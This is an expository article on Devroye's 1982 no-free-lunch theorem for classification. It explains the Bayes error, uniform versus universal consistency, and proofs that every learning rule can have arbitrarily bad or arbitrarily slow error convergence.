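# Devroye's 1982 No-Free-Lunch Theorem for Classification and the Limits of Uniform Consistency

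## The classification problem and three meanings of "consistent"

Classification is the task of sorting new cases into kinds by learning from cases that have already been sorted. For example, a bank sorts payments into honest and fraudulent ones, and a mail program separates spam from wanted mail. The task is called discrimination or pattern recognition in the older statistical literature. Luc Devroye's *Any Discrimination Rule Can Have an Arbitrarily Bad Probability of Error* (1982) proves two limits that hold for every method of learning to classify. First, with any fixed number of examples, every method does almost as badly as a coin toss on some source of data that a perfect classifier could sort without a mistake. Second, for every method and every timetable for approaching the best achievable error, there is a source of data on which the method falls behind the timetable again and again.

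Yet some methods do approach the best achievable error on every data source as the sample grows. These results are compatible, but seeing why requires attention to the order of "for every" and "there is".

### Apples, measurements and the Bayes error

Suppose a fruit packer wants to remove apples that are rotten at the core without cutting them open. A machine measures each apple's weight and firmness. Let X be these measurements, and let Y be 1 if the apple is rotten and 0 if it is sound. The packer does not know the distribution P of the pair (X, Y), which describes how often each combination of measurements and condition, such as soft and rotten, occurs among the apples an orchard delivers.

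A classifier is a function g that gives every possible measurement the label 0 or 1. Its error probability, L(g) = P{g(X) ≠ Y}, is the share of the orchard's apples that it mislabels in the long run.

This share can rarely be zero, because two apples of the same weight and firmness may differ inside. Let η(x) be the probability that an apple with measurements x is rotten. Predicting 1 (rotten) at x is wrong with probability 1 − η(x), and predicting 0 is wrong with probability η(x). The Bayes classifier therefore predicts 1 where η(x) exceeds one half and 0 elsewhere. Its error probability, the Bayes error L*, is the average of min(η(X), 1 − η(X)), which is the lowest error any classifier can achieve under that distribution.

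The Bayes error depends on what one measures, not on how many training examples one has. Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi, in *A Probabilistic Theory of Pattern Recognition* (1996), give an invented example in which a student passes a course if hours of television, daily beers and a third quantity, representing factors such as laziness, add up to less than seven. Somebody who knows all three quantities can predict the result perfectly, so L* = 0. The Bayes error is about 2.0 per cent with television and beer alone, 2.2 per cent with television alone, and 3.0 per cent with no measurements.

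### What a rule learns from n examples

Anyone who knew P could write down the Bayes classifier. The packer has only n examples, (X_1, Y_1), …, (X_n, Y_n), from apples that somebody has measured and then cut open. The theory assumes that these examples are independent draws from the same distribution P that will produce future apples. This assumption limits where the theory applies. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008), in *Statistical Learning Theory*, give drug discovery as a case where it fails, since chemists choose by hand which compounds to test. The theory assumes nothing about P itself.

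A classification rule, or learner, is a sequence of procedures g_n, one for each sample size n. Each g_n takes n labelled examples and returns a classifier for new cases. The classifier's error probability L_n depends on the sample. Averaging L_n over samples gives the expected error E L_n, which is the probability that the rule, given n random examples, mislabels a new case. Devroye and colleagues remark that a practitioner has only the sample at hand and so cares more about L_n than about its average, but both of the 1982 limits concern the average.

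The rule always returns a classifier, and no classifier has an error below L*, so L_n ≥ L* for every sample and E L_n ≥ L*. The gap E L_n − L* is the excess error. The rule's learning curve under P is the expected error E L_n plotted against n.

The simplest example is the nearest-neighbour rule, which gives a new apple the label of the most similar apple in the sample. Suppose, as von Luxburg and Schölkopf do, that the measurement is a number spread evenly between 0 and 1 and that the label is 1 with probability 0.9 whatever the measurement. The Bayes classifier always predicts 1 and errs with probability 0.10. The nearest-neighbour rule copies the label of another, independent case, so it errs whenever the two labels differ, which happens with probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18 however large the sample is.

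Thomas Cover and Peter Hart showed in 1967 that, under certain conditions on the distribution, the expected error of the nearest-neighbour rule converges to at most 2L*, twice the lowest error any rule can achieve. Later proofs established the same bound for every distribution. But the bound applies only in the limit of infinitely many examples. It left open whether the error of some rule converges to L* under every distribution, and how many examples a rule needs to get close to its limiting error.

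### Consistent for one distribution, for each, for all together

A rule is consistent when its excess error goes to zero. This can mean three different things, depending on where the distribution appears in the definition.

- Consistency for one distribution P: for every ε > 0 there is an N such that E L_n − L* ≤ ε for all n ≥ N.
- Universal consistency: for every distribution P and every ε > 0 there is an N such that E L_n − L* ≤ ε for all n ≥ N.
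- Uniform consistency: for every ε > 0 there is an N such that, for every distribution P and all n ≥ N, E L_n − L* ≤ ε.

Under universal consistency, N may depend on P, so the number of apples needed can differ from orchard to orchard. Uniform consistency requires a single number of apples that suffices for all orchards. Equivalently, the worst excess error over all distributions, sup_P (E L_n − L*), must tend to zero as n grows.

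An example with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose there are infinitely many orchards, numbered k = 1, 2, 3, and so on. On orchard k, a certain rule has an excess error of 0.4 until the sample size n reaches k apples, and 0.4 × k/n from then on.

| Number of examples n | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excess error on orchard 10 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.004 | 0.0004 |
| Largest excess error over all orchards | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

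Every orchard's curve falls to zero, though the curve for orchard 1,000,000 starts falling only after a million apples. The bottom line, which shows the worst value across orchards at each sample size n, stays at 0.4 because orchards numbered n and above are all still at 0.4. This line is not the learning curve of any single orchard, and the orchard that supplies the worst value can change with n. The rule is therefore consistent for each orchard in this family but not uniformly consistent.

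Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Universal Learning*, draw a similar picture, with curves that each fall exponentially fast under an upper envelope that falls no faster than 1/n. In their view, practitioners see a single curve. To observe the envelope, they would have to train on many data sources and keep only the worst result at each sample size. This is a fair description of practice, but a packer who must decide how many apples to cut open before knowing anything about the orchard needs a bound on the envelope. A guarantee that each curve eventually falls does not help with that decision.

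Authors use these terms differently. In *On Learnability, Complexity and Stability*, Villa, Rosasco and Poggio (2013) define uniform consistency through the probability that the excess error of the learned classifier exceeds ε, and require the largest such probability over all distributions to tend to zero as the sample grows. This is equivalent to the definition by averages because the excess error lies between 0 and 1, so its average is at most ε plus the probability of exceeding ε, and that probability is at most the average divided by ε. They also call a set of classifiers "universal" if it is rich enough to come arbitrarily close to the Bayes error under every distribution. Most of the literature on consistency instead uses the word for a rule that is consistent under every distribution.

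### Hypothesis classes, and what "large" means

Much of learning theory measures a rule against a narrower target than the Bayes error. It starts from a hypothesis class H, a set of classifiers fixed before anyone sees the data. For the packer, H might contain one classifier for each firmness cut-off t, which labels an apple rotten if its firmness is below t.

A distribution is realizable for H if the smallest error in the class, inf L(h) over h in H, is zero; the class then contains classifiers with error zero or arbitrarily close to it. An orchard in which every rotten apple is softer than every sound one is realizable for the cut-offs. Realizability forces L* = 0, since the best classifier overall is at least as good as the best in H. The agnostic setting drops the assumption and compares the learner with whatever the best classifier in H achieves, good or bad. That target may lie well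 above L*, and the excess over the Bayes error then splits in two:

E L_n − L* = (E L_n − inf L(h)) + (inf L(h) − L*).

The first bracket is the estimation error, which comes from having only n examples. The second is the approximation error, which comes from the choice of H and does not shrink with more data. Uniform consistency can be defined in both the realizable and the agnostic setting. In each, for any given tolerance, a single sample size must be enough to bring the learner's error within that tolerance of inf L(h) for every allowed distribution.

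If H contains every classifier, the approximation error disappears and "realizable" just means L* = 0. This is the setting of Devroye's fixed-sample limit. The trouble comes from H being too large, in the sense that it can fit every labelling of ever larger sets of cases. The number of classifiers in H does not matter in itself. For example, there are too many firmness cut-offs to put in a numbered list, even an infinite one. Yet given two apples of different firmness, no cut-off labels the firmer one rotten and the softer one sound. Another class contains the classifiers that label an apple rotten when its firmness falls in one of finitely many intervals with rational end points. These can all be put in a numbered list, so in the set theorist's sense there are fewer of them than there are cut-offs. But for every labelling of any finite batch of apples of different firmness, one of these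 classifiers fits. The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, measures this ability to fit labellings and determines which classes allow uniform consistency.

### The paper of 1982

Devroye came to these questions as a doctoral student at the University of Texas, working with Terry Wagner, who had been deeply influenced by Cover's results. In 1974 Wagner had Devroye read Vapnik and Chervonenkis, who were then little known. Three years later Charles Stone settled one of the open questions by showing that universally consistent rules exist. The question of how fast the error converges remained, though Cover had partly addressed it in 1968. Cover showed that for every rule and every δ > 0, however small, there is a distribution under which the excess error is at least 1/n^δ for infinitely many n.

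Devroye's paper appeared on pages 154 to 157 of the March 1982 issue of *IEEE Transactions on Pattern Analysis and Machine Intelligence*. Its abstract begins with a generalization of Cover's result. For any rule, any Bayes error L* between zero and one half, and any sequence of positive numbers a_n that tends to zero, however slowly, there is a distribution with that Bayes error, "not depending upon n", under which the expected error is larger than L* + a_n for infinitely many n. In the table of orchards, this result concerns a single row, because the distribution stays fixed as n grows.

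The other result concerns the bottom row of the table. For every rule and every sample size n, the supremum of the expected error over all distributions with L* = 0 is at least one half. This means that for any number below one half, some such distribution gives an expected error above it. Ignoring the examples and tossing a coin gives an error of one half under every distribution, so no rule has a better worst-case guarantee than the coin, even when the measurements determine every label. Because the worst-case excess error does not shrink as n grows, uniform consistency over all distributions is impossible.

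Devroye concluded in the abstract that no nontrivial upper bound on the error can hold for all distributions, and that any theorem about the speed of convergence has to assume something about the distribution. Neither result contradicts Stone's. As Devroye and Lugosi (1995) later explained, the slow-rate result uses one fixed distribution for all n, whereas in worst-case bounds at a given sample size the bad distribution changes with n.

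The name "no free lunch" came after Devroye's theorem. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, trace its first use in print for this kind of learning to David Wolpert's papers from 1995 and 1996; Wolpert credits the phrase to D. Haussler. Wolpert's theorems average a learner's performance over all possible learning situations with equal weight, whereas Devroye finds, for each rule, a particular distribution on which it performs poorly. Later authors extended the name to results of Devroye's kind. The textbook *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) uses it for a finite-sample theorem: if a learner has too few examples for the size of its domain, there is a target that some classifier gets entirely right but on which the learner has, with probability at least one tenth, an error of at least one tenth. Villa and colleagues report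 that the name is used for the statement that no class able to approach the Bayes error under every distribution is uniformly learnable, and the proof they cite relies on Devroye's fixed-sample theorem.

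## For any sample size, some distribution defeats the rule

The proof of the fixed-sample limit needs little more than coin tosses. Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi (1996), in *Slow Rates of Convergence*, the chapter of their book on the limits of 1982, give the theorem in this form:

For any sample size n, any classification rule g_n and any ε > 0, there is a distribution of (X, Y) with Bayes error L* = 0 under which E L_n ≥ 1/2 − ε.

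The distribution comes last in this statement, so it may depend on n, the rule and ε. Noise cannot explain the rule's high error, because L* = 0 means that every example has its correct label.

### The proof

The proof spreads the cases over so many points that the sample misses nearly all of them, and it assigns the labels by coin toss.

Choose a large whole number K, and let X take each of the values 1, 2, …, K with probability 1/K. For the fruit packer, these are K equally common kinds of apple. The labels come from the binary digits of a number b between 0 and 1, with b_x, the x-th digit after the point, as the label of x. With K = 5 and b = 0.10110, kinds 1, 3 and 4 are rotten and kinds 2 and 5 are sound. Every labelling of the K values corresponds to some b, so there are 2^K different distributions of this kind. Each has L* = 0, because the classifier that gives x the label b_x is always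 correct. Let R_n(b) be the expected error of the rule under the distribution that b defines.

The proof uses averaging to show that R_n(b) is large for some b, which requires no knowledge of how the rule works. A number B is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, so its binary digits are independent tosses of a fair coin. The sample points X_1, …, X_n and the new case X are drawn independently of B. The average of R_n(B) is then the probability that the rule mislabels the new case, taken over all of these random draws.

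Suppose first that X differs from every sample point. The rule's prediction depends only on X, on the sample points and on their labels. The correct answer is the digit B_X, a coin toss independent of all of these. Whatever the rule predicts, it is wrong with probability exactly one half. If X does coincide with a sample point, the rule may have remembered the label, so the proof counts its error there as zero. Each sample point misses X with probability 1 − 1/K, and therefore

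E R_n(B) ≥ 1/2 × P{X differs from X_1, …, X_n} = 1/2 × (1 − 1/K)^n.

An average cannot exceed every value that goes into it, so at least one b has R_n(b) ≥ 1/2 × (1 − 1/K)^n. This b defines the bad distribution. Since (1 − 1/K)^n is at least 1 − n/K, the error is at least 1/2 − n/(2K). Choosing K ≥ n/(2ε) makes this bound at least 1/2 − ε, which completes the proof.

This argument uses the probabilistic method, which proves that something exists by showing that a random candidate has the desired property on average. Sutherland (2025) notes in *PAC Learning; No Free Lunch* that mathematicians often credit the method to Paul Erdős.

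The smallest case, with two points and one example, fits in a table. A copying rule gives both points the example's label. A contrary rule gives the example's point that same label and the other point the opposite label.

| Labels of points 1 and 2 | Expected error, copying rule | Expected error, contrary rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0, 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
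| Average | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The formula gives the correct value, 1/2 × (1 − 1/2) = 1/4. The two rules fail on different labellings, which is why the distribution in the theorem can depend on the rule.

The bound is also the best possible for this family of distributions. A rule that repeats the label of any point it has seen and tosses a coin for the rest has an expected error of exactly 1/2 × (1 − 1/K)^n under each of the 2^K labellings.

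### One hundred million examples

A large sample does not escape the theorem; it only requires a larger K. With n = 100 million, the bound takes these values:

| Number of points K | Some labelling gives an expected error of at least |
|---|---|
| 100 million (K = n) | 0.18 |
| 1 billion (K = 10n) | 0.45 |
| 10 billion (K = 100n) | 0.495 |

A machine that records weight and firmness on scales of 100,000 steps each can distinguish ten billion kinds of apple, and so can a questionnaire with 34 yes-or-no questions. Devroye and colleagues conclude that no rule is guaranteed, with 100 million examples, to come within 1/4 of the Bayes error under every distribution.

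Bad labellings are also common within the family. Suppose each of the ten billion kinds is labelled by a coin toss. Any sample of 100 million leaves at least 99 per cent of the kinds unseen, and the rule will get very nearly half of those wrong. The rule's expected error on the resulting labelling is almost certain to exceed 0.49. Yet for each labelling, a rule that ignores the sample and always returns that labelling makes no mistakes.

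### Coins, computing power and knowledge of the inputs

The proof uses only the fact that the rule's prediction for an unseen point cannot depend on that point's label, so several apparent ways to avoid the result fail.

A rule may make random choices. These are independent of B, so an unseen label is still equally likely to take either value once their outcomes are known. Devroye and Lugosi (1995), in *Lower Bounds in Pattern Recognition and Learning*, confirm that their lower bounds, which extend the 1982 theorem to smaller classes of classifiers, also hold for randomised rules.

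More computing power does not help either, because g_n can be any function of the sample, however long it takes to compute. The theorem therefore differs from results about computational difficulty, such as one by van Rooij and colleagues that Sutherland discusses. That result implies, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, that no reasonably fast algorithm beats random guessing on every distribution whose labels a circuit of limited size can compute. With unlimited time, a learner could search through all circuits of that size for one that fits the examples. In Devroye's setting such a search would not help, because the sample fits every possible labelling of the unseen points equally well.

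The same argument applies even if the packer chooses which apples to cut open instead of taking them at random, because n examples reveal the labels of at most n kinds. It then gives an error of at least 1/2 × (1 − n/K) for some labelling, which is still 0.45 when K = 10n.

Knowing the distribution of the inputs does not help either. In the proof, X is uniform on the same K points under every labelling, and the argument holds even if the rule is designed for that distribution. So even unlimited unlabelled examples would not help, because they only give information about the distribution of X, which is already built into the rule.

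The theorem also holds when X has a density. Suppose X is uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, the interval is divided into K cells of equal length, and every point in cell i has the label b_i. The rule now has access to each example's exact position within its cell, but these positions carry no information about the labels. The chance that no example falls in the new case's cell is again (1 − 1/K)^n, and the rest of the proof is unchanged. The same argument works for any other distribution with a density if the cells are chosen to have equal probability.

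In this version, apples similar enough to share a cell have the same label, but the examples are too far apart to show it. However large n is, most cells contain no example if the cells are narrow enough.

How evenly the inputs spread does matter. If point i has probability p_i instead of 1/K, the same argument gives the bound

1/2 × Σ p_i (1 − p_i)^n,

where the sum is the average probability that a new case falls on an unseen point. If half of all apples belong to a single common kind and the other half are spread over a huge number of rare ones, the bound is close to 1/4 rather than 1/2. *Overfitting has a limitation* (2025) pursues this point with Rényi entropy, a measure of how evenly a distribution spreads over its points. An upper limit on this entropy can exclude the uniform distribution on which the usual proof relies. The paper proves a version of the theorem for such uneven inputs,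 in which a bad labelling still exists for sample sizes up to a certain limit. A packer who knows that nearly all apples belong to a few hundred kinds can therefore expect to learn from a modest sample, whatever the labels are.

### The textbook version and its constants

Many students meet the theorem in a weaker form. In *Understanding Machine Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) consider a learner that sees m examples from a domain of more than 2m points. They prove that for every such learner, there is a distribution on which some classifier makes no errors but the learner has an error of at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. In Hazan's *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization*, both bounds are 1/10.

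Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David spread X evenly over 2m points and count labellings instead of tossing coins. If the sample misses a point v, the labellings fall into pairs that differ only at v. Both labellings in a pair produce the same labelled sample, so the learner makes the same prediction at v for both, which is right for one and wrong for the other. The learner is therefore wrong at v for exactly half of all labellings.

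The constants are weaker for two reasons. One is the size of the domain. A sample of m covers at most half of 2m points, so at least half remain unseen, and the average error is at least 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. This bound is loose because random samples contain repeats. For large m, the unseen share averages about 0.61, which would give a bound of 0.30. A larger domain gives the stronger result. An exercise in *Understanding Machine Learning* is to prove a bound of 1/2 − 1/(2k) on a domain of km points, and one in Hazan's book is to prove a bound of 1/2 − ε.

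The other loss comes from turning an average into a probability. Let p be the probability that the error is at least 1/8. The error never exceeds 1, so its average is at most p + (1 − p)/8. Since the average is at least 1/4, p must be at least 1/7. The same calculation with Hazan's threshold of 1/10 gives a probability of at least 1/6, which the book rounds down to 1/10.

This second step allows for a learner that is completely wrong on one sample in seven and does fairly well on the others. For a typical labelling, no learner behaves like that. If m = 100, at least 100 of the 200 points are unseen. To get an error below 1/8, the learner must mislabel fewer than 25 points. If coin tosses decide the labels, the chance that it mislabels fewer than 25 of the unseen points is less than one in a million. So there is a labelling on which the error is at least 1/8 with probability above 0.999999,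 much higher than the 1/7 that the short proof gives.

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David stress that another learner can succeed on the distribution that defeats the first. Suppose a learner knows that the correct labelling of the 200 points is on a list of 1,000, and picks any labelling on the list that fits all 100 examples. A listed labelling with an error of 1/8 or more fits 100 random examples with probability at most (7/8)^100, or about 1.6 in a million. The chance that any such labelling fits them all is therefore below 0.2 per cent. Without the list, the learner would have to consider all 2^200 possible labellings.

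Hirata (2026), in *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning*, formalized the proof of the textbook version in the proof assistant Isabelle, which checked it. The formal statement requires the learner's prediction to be a measurable function of the sample and the new case together, a condition the textbook doesn't state. Without some such condition, the probability of an error might not be defined.

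### No rule is uniformly consistent over all classifiers

Let H be the class of all measurable classifiers on an infinite domain such as the interval from 0 to 1. Every distribution in the proof is realizable for H, since H contains the classifier that gives each cell its correct label. The theorem therefore rules out uniform consistency over H in the realizable setting. The agnostic setting also allows these distributions, so uniform consistency fails there too.

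The weaker textbook constants are enough for this conclusion, because any fixed positive lower bound on the error keeps it from tending to zero. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David state the result in terms of PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning. A class is PAC learnable if some learner has, for every tolerance ε and failure probability δ, one sample size that keeps the probability of an error above ε below δ for every realizable distribution. This amounts to uniform consistency in the realizable setting. The class of all functions on an infinite domain is not PAC learnable, because no sample size works for a tolerance below 1/8 and a failure probability below 1/7.

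This result requires an infinite domain, because on a fixed finite domain a learner can memorise labels until it has seen nearly every point with non-negligible probability. The proof still works if the class omits some classifiers, as long as the class shatters arbitrarily large finite sets. One of those sets then replaces the K points.

The number of points, K, has to grow with the sample size. If K is fixed at ten billion, the rule that memorises labels and tosses a coin for unseen points has an expected error of 0.495 at 100 million examples under every labelling, but only about 0.00002 at 100 billion. Under each distribution in the family, this rule's error falls exponentially fast once n is well past K. The fixed-sample theorem therefore leaves open whether some rule could approach the Bayes error at a single rate under every fixed distribution, with only the constants depending on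 the distribution.

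## Convergence can be slower than any rate fixed in advance

The bad distribution in the fixed-sample theorem changes with the sample size, so the theorem does not rule out a weaker guarantee. Some rule might have an excess error of at most c/n on every orchard, with a constant c that is small for simple orchards and enormous for complicated ones. The packer would not know c, but would know that ten times as many apples cut the bound tenfold. Antos and Lugosi point out that lower bounds whose bad distribution changes with n cannot exclude even an error that falls exponentially fast under every fixed distribution.

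No classification rule guarantees a rate of convergence, whether c/n or any other, that holds for every distribution. For any rule and any rate, there is a fixed distribution on which the rule converges more slowly.

### Three theorems, from 1968 to 1996

This result reached its present form in three steps, which differ in the rates they cover and in how often E L_n ≥ L* + a_n. Here a rate is a sequence of positive numbers a_n that tends to zero.

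| Result | Timetables covered | Sample sizes at which the rule falls behind |
|---|---|---|
| Cover, 1968 | 1/n^δ, for any δ > 0 | infinitely many |
| Devroye, 1982 | any sequence tending to zero | infinitely many |
| Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi, 1996 | any sequence tending to zero that never rises and starts at 1/16 or less | all |

In each row, the distribution depends on the rule and the timetable but not on n. Cover's *Rates of Convergence for Nearest Neighbor Procedures* already ruled out the guarantee c/n. With δ = 1/2, the excess error is at least 1/√n for infinitely many n, and 1/√n exceeds c/n once n > c². But Cover's theorem does not rule out a guarantee such as c/log n, because 1/log n falls more slowly than every power of 1/n.

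Devroye's theorem rules out every such guarantee. Suppose someone claims that a rule's excess error is at most c × r_n, where r_n tends to zero and the constant c may depend on the distribution. The sequence a_n = √r_n also tends to zero, but more slowly, so by the theorem there is a distribution for which the rule's excess error reaches a_n infinitely often. Since a_n/r_n grows without limit, that error cannot stay below c × r_n for any c.

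A rule that misses the chosen rate at infinitely many sample sizes could still meet it at most of them, for example by missing it only at n = 10, 10^10, 10^100 and so on. The theorem in the 1996 book excludes this possibility too, because on the bad distribution the rule misses the rate at every n. Cesa-Bianchi (2026) calls this version "No Free Lunch" in *Consistency and nonparametric algorithms*, while other textbooks use that name for the fixed-sample theorem.

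### Unseen cases can last as long as one likes

The fixed-sample proof spreads X evenly over K points. To be difficult at every sample size, one distribution needs infinitely many points, with probabilities p_1 ≥ p_2 ≥ … that shrink slowly. The label of point i is again a binary digit b_i, so L* = 0. The expected mass of the points that n draws miss is

u_n = Σ p_i (1 − p_i)^n.

Berend and Kontorovich (2011), in *The Missing Mass Problem*, study how fast u_n falls. It tends to zero whatever the p_i are, because every point eventually appears, but it can do so arbitrarily slowly. For any sequence 1 > r_1 > r_2 > … that tends to zero, they find a distribution with u_n > r_n for every n.

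The construction keeps enough mass on points that n draws will probably miss. It divides the mass into portions of size r_1 − r_2, r_2 − r_3 and so on, and splits the portion r_n − r_{n+1} into points that each have probability below 1/n². This portion and the later ones have total mass r_n. All n draws miss any given point in them with probability at least (1 − 1/n²)^n, which is above 0.9 once n exceeds 10. So u_n is at least 0.9 r_n, and starting from a slightly larger sequence compensates for the factor of 0.9. For small n, every point can be split in half repeatedly until the first few draws miss nearly all the mass.

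A slowly falling u_n is enough to prove a result like Devroye's 1982 theorem for L* = 0, using little more than the random labels from the fixed-sample proof. For a fixed rule, the share of the unseen mass that it mislabels on average after n draws lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the labelling b. Averaged over random labellings, this share is exactly one half for every n, because the label of an unseen point is a fair coin toss.

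Suppose that for every labelling the share stayed below 0.4 from some sample size onwards, which may depend on the labelling. As n grows, the share would eventually be below 0.4 for almost all labellings, so the average share would fall to about 0.4 or less. This contradicts the value of one half. Some labelling therefore has a share of at least 0.4 for infinitely many n, and at those sample sizes the rule's expected error is at least 0.4 u_n. If the p_i keep u_n above 2.5 a_n, the error exceeds a_n infinitely often.

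This argument does not cover the sample sizes in between. A rule may change its guesses for unseen points whenever n changes, so it may guess badly on a labelling at n = 100 and well on the same labelling at n = 101. Proving that one labelling is bad at every n requires more than an average over labellings. The probability that a random labelling turns out well for the rule must be small enough at each n that these probabilities sum to less than one half over all n.

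### One labelling that is bad at every sample size

Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi state the theorem as follows:

Let a_1 ≥ a_2 ≥ … be positive numbers that tend to zero, with a_1 ≤ 1/16. For every classification rule there is a distribution with L* = 0 under which E L_n ≥ a_n for all n.

As before, B is a random labelling made of independent fair coin tosses B_1, B_2, …. The proof shows that, with probability above one half over both the labelling and the sample, the error L_n is at least 2a_n for all n at once.

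After n draws, the rule has seen at most n points. In the case most favourable to the rule, these are the n most common ones, and the unseen mass is the tail

T_n = p_{n+1} + p_{n+2} + ….

In any other case the unseen points are at least as heavy. Among the first n + j points, at least j remain unseen, so the j-th most common unseen point has a probability of at least p_{n+j}. The rule mislabels each unseen point with probability one half, independently of the others. The mass it mislabels is therefore at least as likely to be large as

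W_n = p_{n+1}B_{n+1} + p_{n+2}B_{n+2} + …,

which has an average of T_n/2. The proof needs W_n to be at least 2a_n with a very high probability. For that, the tail must satisfy two conditions at every n:

- Mass: T_n ≥ 8a_n.
- Evenness: T_n ≥ 32 n p_{n+1}.

The mass condition makes the average of W_n at least 4a_n, twice what the proof needs, but W_n could still fall far below its average. If a single point held nearly all of the tail, the rule would guess that point's label correctly half the time, and W_n would then be close to zero. The evenness condition prevents this by limiting each point to a fraction 1/(32n) of the tail. W_n then behaves like the outcome of at least 32n coin tosses, so it becomes less likely to fall to half its average as n grows.

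To put a number on this, the proof uses Chernoff's method, which bounds the probability of an unusual sum through the average of an exponential. For any s > 0,

P{W_n < 2a_n} ≤ e^(2s a_n) × E e^(−s W_n).

Because the coin tosses are independent, the last average is a product with one factor (1 + e^(−s p_i))/2 for each i > n. Each factor is at most exp(−s p_i/2 + s² p_i²/4). No p_i in the tail exceeds p_{n+1}, so the whole product is at most

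exp(−s T_n/2 + s² p_{n+1} T_n/4).

By the mass condition, 2a_n ≤ T_n/4. With s = 1/(2p_{n+1}), the three terms in the exponent are T_n/(8p_{n+1}), −T_n/(4p_{n+1}) and T_n/(16p_{n+1}), which add up to −T_n/(16p_{n+1}). By the evenness condition this is at most −2n. So

P{W_n < 2a_n} ≤ e^(−2n).

The bound is 0.135 for one example, 0.018 for two and 0.0025 for three. The bounds for all n add up to 1/(e² − 1), or about 0.16, so L_n ≥ 2a_n holds at every n with probability at least 0.84.

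This probability of 0.84 is an average over labellings, so for some labelling b the error is at least 2a_n with probability at least 0.84. The expected error for b is then at least 0.84 × 2a_n, which is larger than a_n. Any probability above one half would be enough to make the expected error larger than a_n.

The proof shows slightly more than the theorem claims. On the labelling b, at least 84 per cent of packers who keep collecting apples and retraining the rule would see an error of 2a_n or more at every stage. The average learning curve is therefore slow because most packers learn slowly, not because a few draw disastrous samples.

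### Building the tail

The remaining step is to show that, for any rate fixed in advance, some probabilities p_i satisfy both conditions. Lemma 7.1 in the 1996 book proves this. To meet the conditions, the tail must stay heavy for a long time and be spread over many rare points, while the p_i still add up to 1.

The lemma divides the points into consecutive blocks. The first block has mass 1/2, the next 1/4, the next 1/8, and so on, so the total is 1. Within a block, p_i is proportional to 1/i. Block k, which has mass 1/2^k, then has

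p_i = 1/(2^k × H_k × i),

where H_k is the sum of 1/i over the block.

Suppose n lies in block k. The tail includes all later blocks, so T_n is at least 1/2^(k+1) + 1/2^(k+2) + …, which equals 1/2^k. The product n p_n is 1/(2^k H_k) throughout the block. If the block is long enough for H_k to reach 32, then 32 n p_n ≤ 1/2^k ≤ T_n, and the evenness condition holds. The lemma also lets H_k increase from block to block, which keeps the p_i in decreasing order.

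The mass condition requires that block k not begin until the timetable satisfies 8a_n ≤ 1/2^k. Block 2 can therefore begin only once a_n is at most 1/32, and block 3 only once it is at most 1/64. A slower timetable makes the blocks longer, but every block eventually begins because a_n tends to zero. The speed of the timetable matters only at this step.

Block 1 must begin at n = 1, so it requires 8a_1 ≤ 1/2, which is the condition a_1 ≤ 1/16. The 8 comes from three factors of 2: the rule mislabels only half of the unseen mass on average, the proof lets W_n fall to half of that, and the step from a probability to an expected error may lose another half. The remaining factor of 2 in the 16 comes from half of all the mass lying in the first block.

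The sequence's starting value needs some upper limit, because a coin toss has an error of one half under every distribution, but the limit need not be 1/16. Putting less probability on the first block and spreading the tail more evenly would let the sequence start at any number below one half. Cesa-Bianchi accordingly states the theorem with an unspecified constant in place of 1/16. The condition also doesn't restrict how slowly the sequence can decrease, because a sequence that starts above 1/16 eventually drops below it, and the theorem applies from there on.

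The blocks are very long. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows only like the logarithm of the number of terms, and it takes about 4 × 10^13 terms to reach 32. The first block therefore needs about 44 trillion points. The most common point has probability 1/64, the next 1/128, and the rarest about one in three quadrillion. The second block extends to at least point number 3 × 10^27. These numbers are unrealistically large for a problem like sorting apples, mostly because the proof uses generous constants. A much simpler distribution already produces very slow learning.

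### A distribution on which halving the error means squaring the sample

Let p_i = c/(i ln² i) for i = 2, 3, 4, and so on, where ln is the natural logarithm and c ≈ 0.474 makes the p_i sum to 1. The terms 1/(i ln² i) have a finite sum, about 2.11, but only just, since the sum would be infinite with ln i in place of ln² i.

The mass beyond point m is close to c/ln m. After n draws, the sample probably includes the points with probability well above 1/n and misses those with probability well below it. The probabilities fall to around 1/n near point number n/ln² n, whose logarithm is roughly ln n when n is very large. So the unseen mass should fall like c/ln n.

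A theorem by Karlin, which *Notes on the occupancy problem with infinitely many boxes* proves in a general form, makes this exact. The theorem uses the number of points with probability at least x to derive the expected number of points that appear exactly once in the sample. For this distribution, the first number is about c/(x ln²(1/x)) and the second is about c n/ln n. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) explains that the expected unseen mass is close to the second number divided by n, which is about c/ln n. The same paper shows that almost all the distinct points in such a sample appear only once, and that the unseen mass varies little between samples, with a relative variation of order 1/√n.

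The logarithm of n² is twice the logarithm of n. To halve the unseen mass, one therefore has to square the sample size. Evaluating u_n directly gives these values:

| Number of examples n | Unseen mass u_n | Expected error of a rule that memorises labels and tosses a coin for the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.195 | 0.098 |
| 10,000 | 0.087 | 0.043 |
| 100 million | 0.036 | 0.018 |
| 10^16 | 0.016 | 0.008 |

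Each row squares the sample size of the row above and cuts the error by slightly more than half. The limit c/ln n approximates the error poorly at these sizes. For 10,000 examples it gives 0.051 instead of 0.087, because ln(n/ln² n) is still well below ln n. The memorising rule would need more than 10^100 examples to bring its error down to 0.001.

A hundred examples are enough to bring the error below 10 per cent, because a few kinds of apple are very common. The most common kind makes up 49 per cent of the crop and the next 13 per cent. The theorem concerns how slowly the error can fall after that.

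For every rule, however sophisticated, there is a single labelling of these points on which its expected error is at least 0.1/ln n for every n ≥ 20. The points beyond the n most common have total probability of about c/ln n, and for n ≥ 20 this probability is spread evenly enough for the Chernoff bound to work. The resulting bounds on the failure probabilities add up to less than 0.1 over all n ≥ 20, so one labelling works for every such n.

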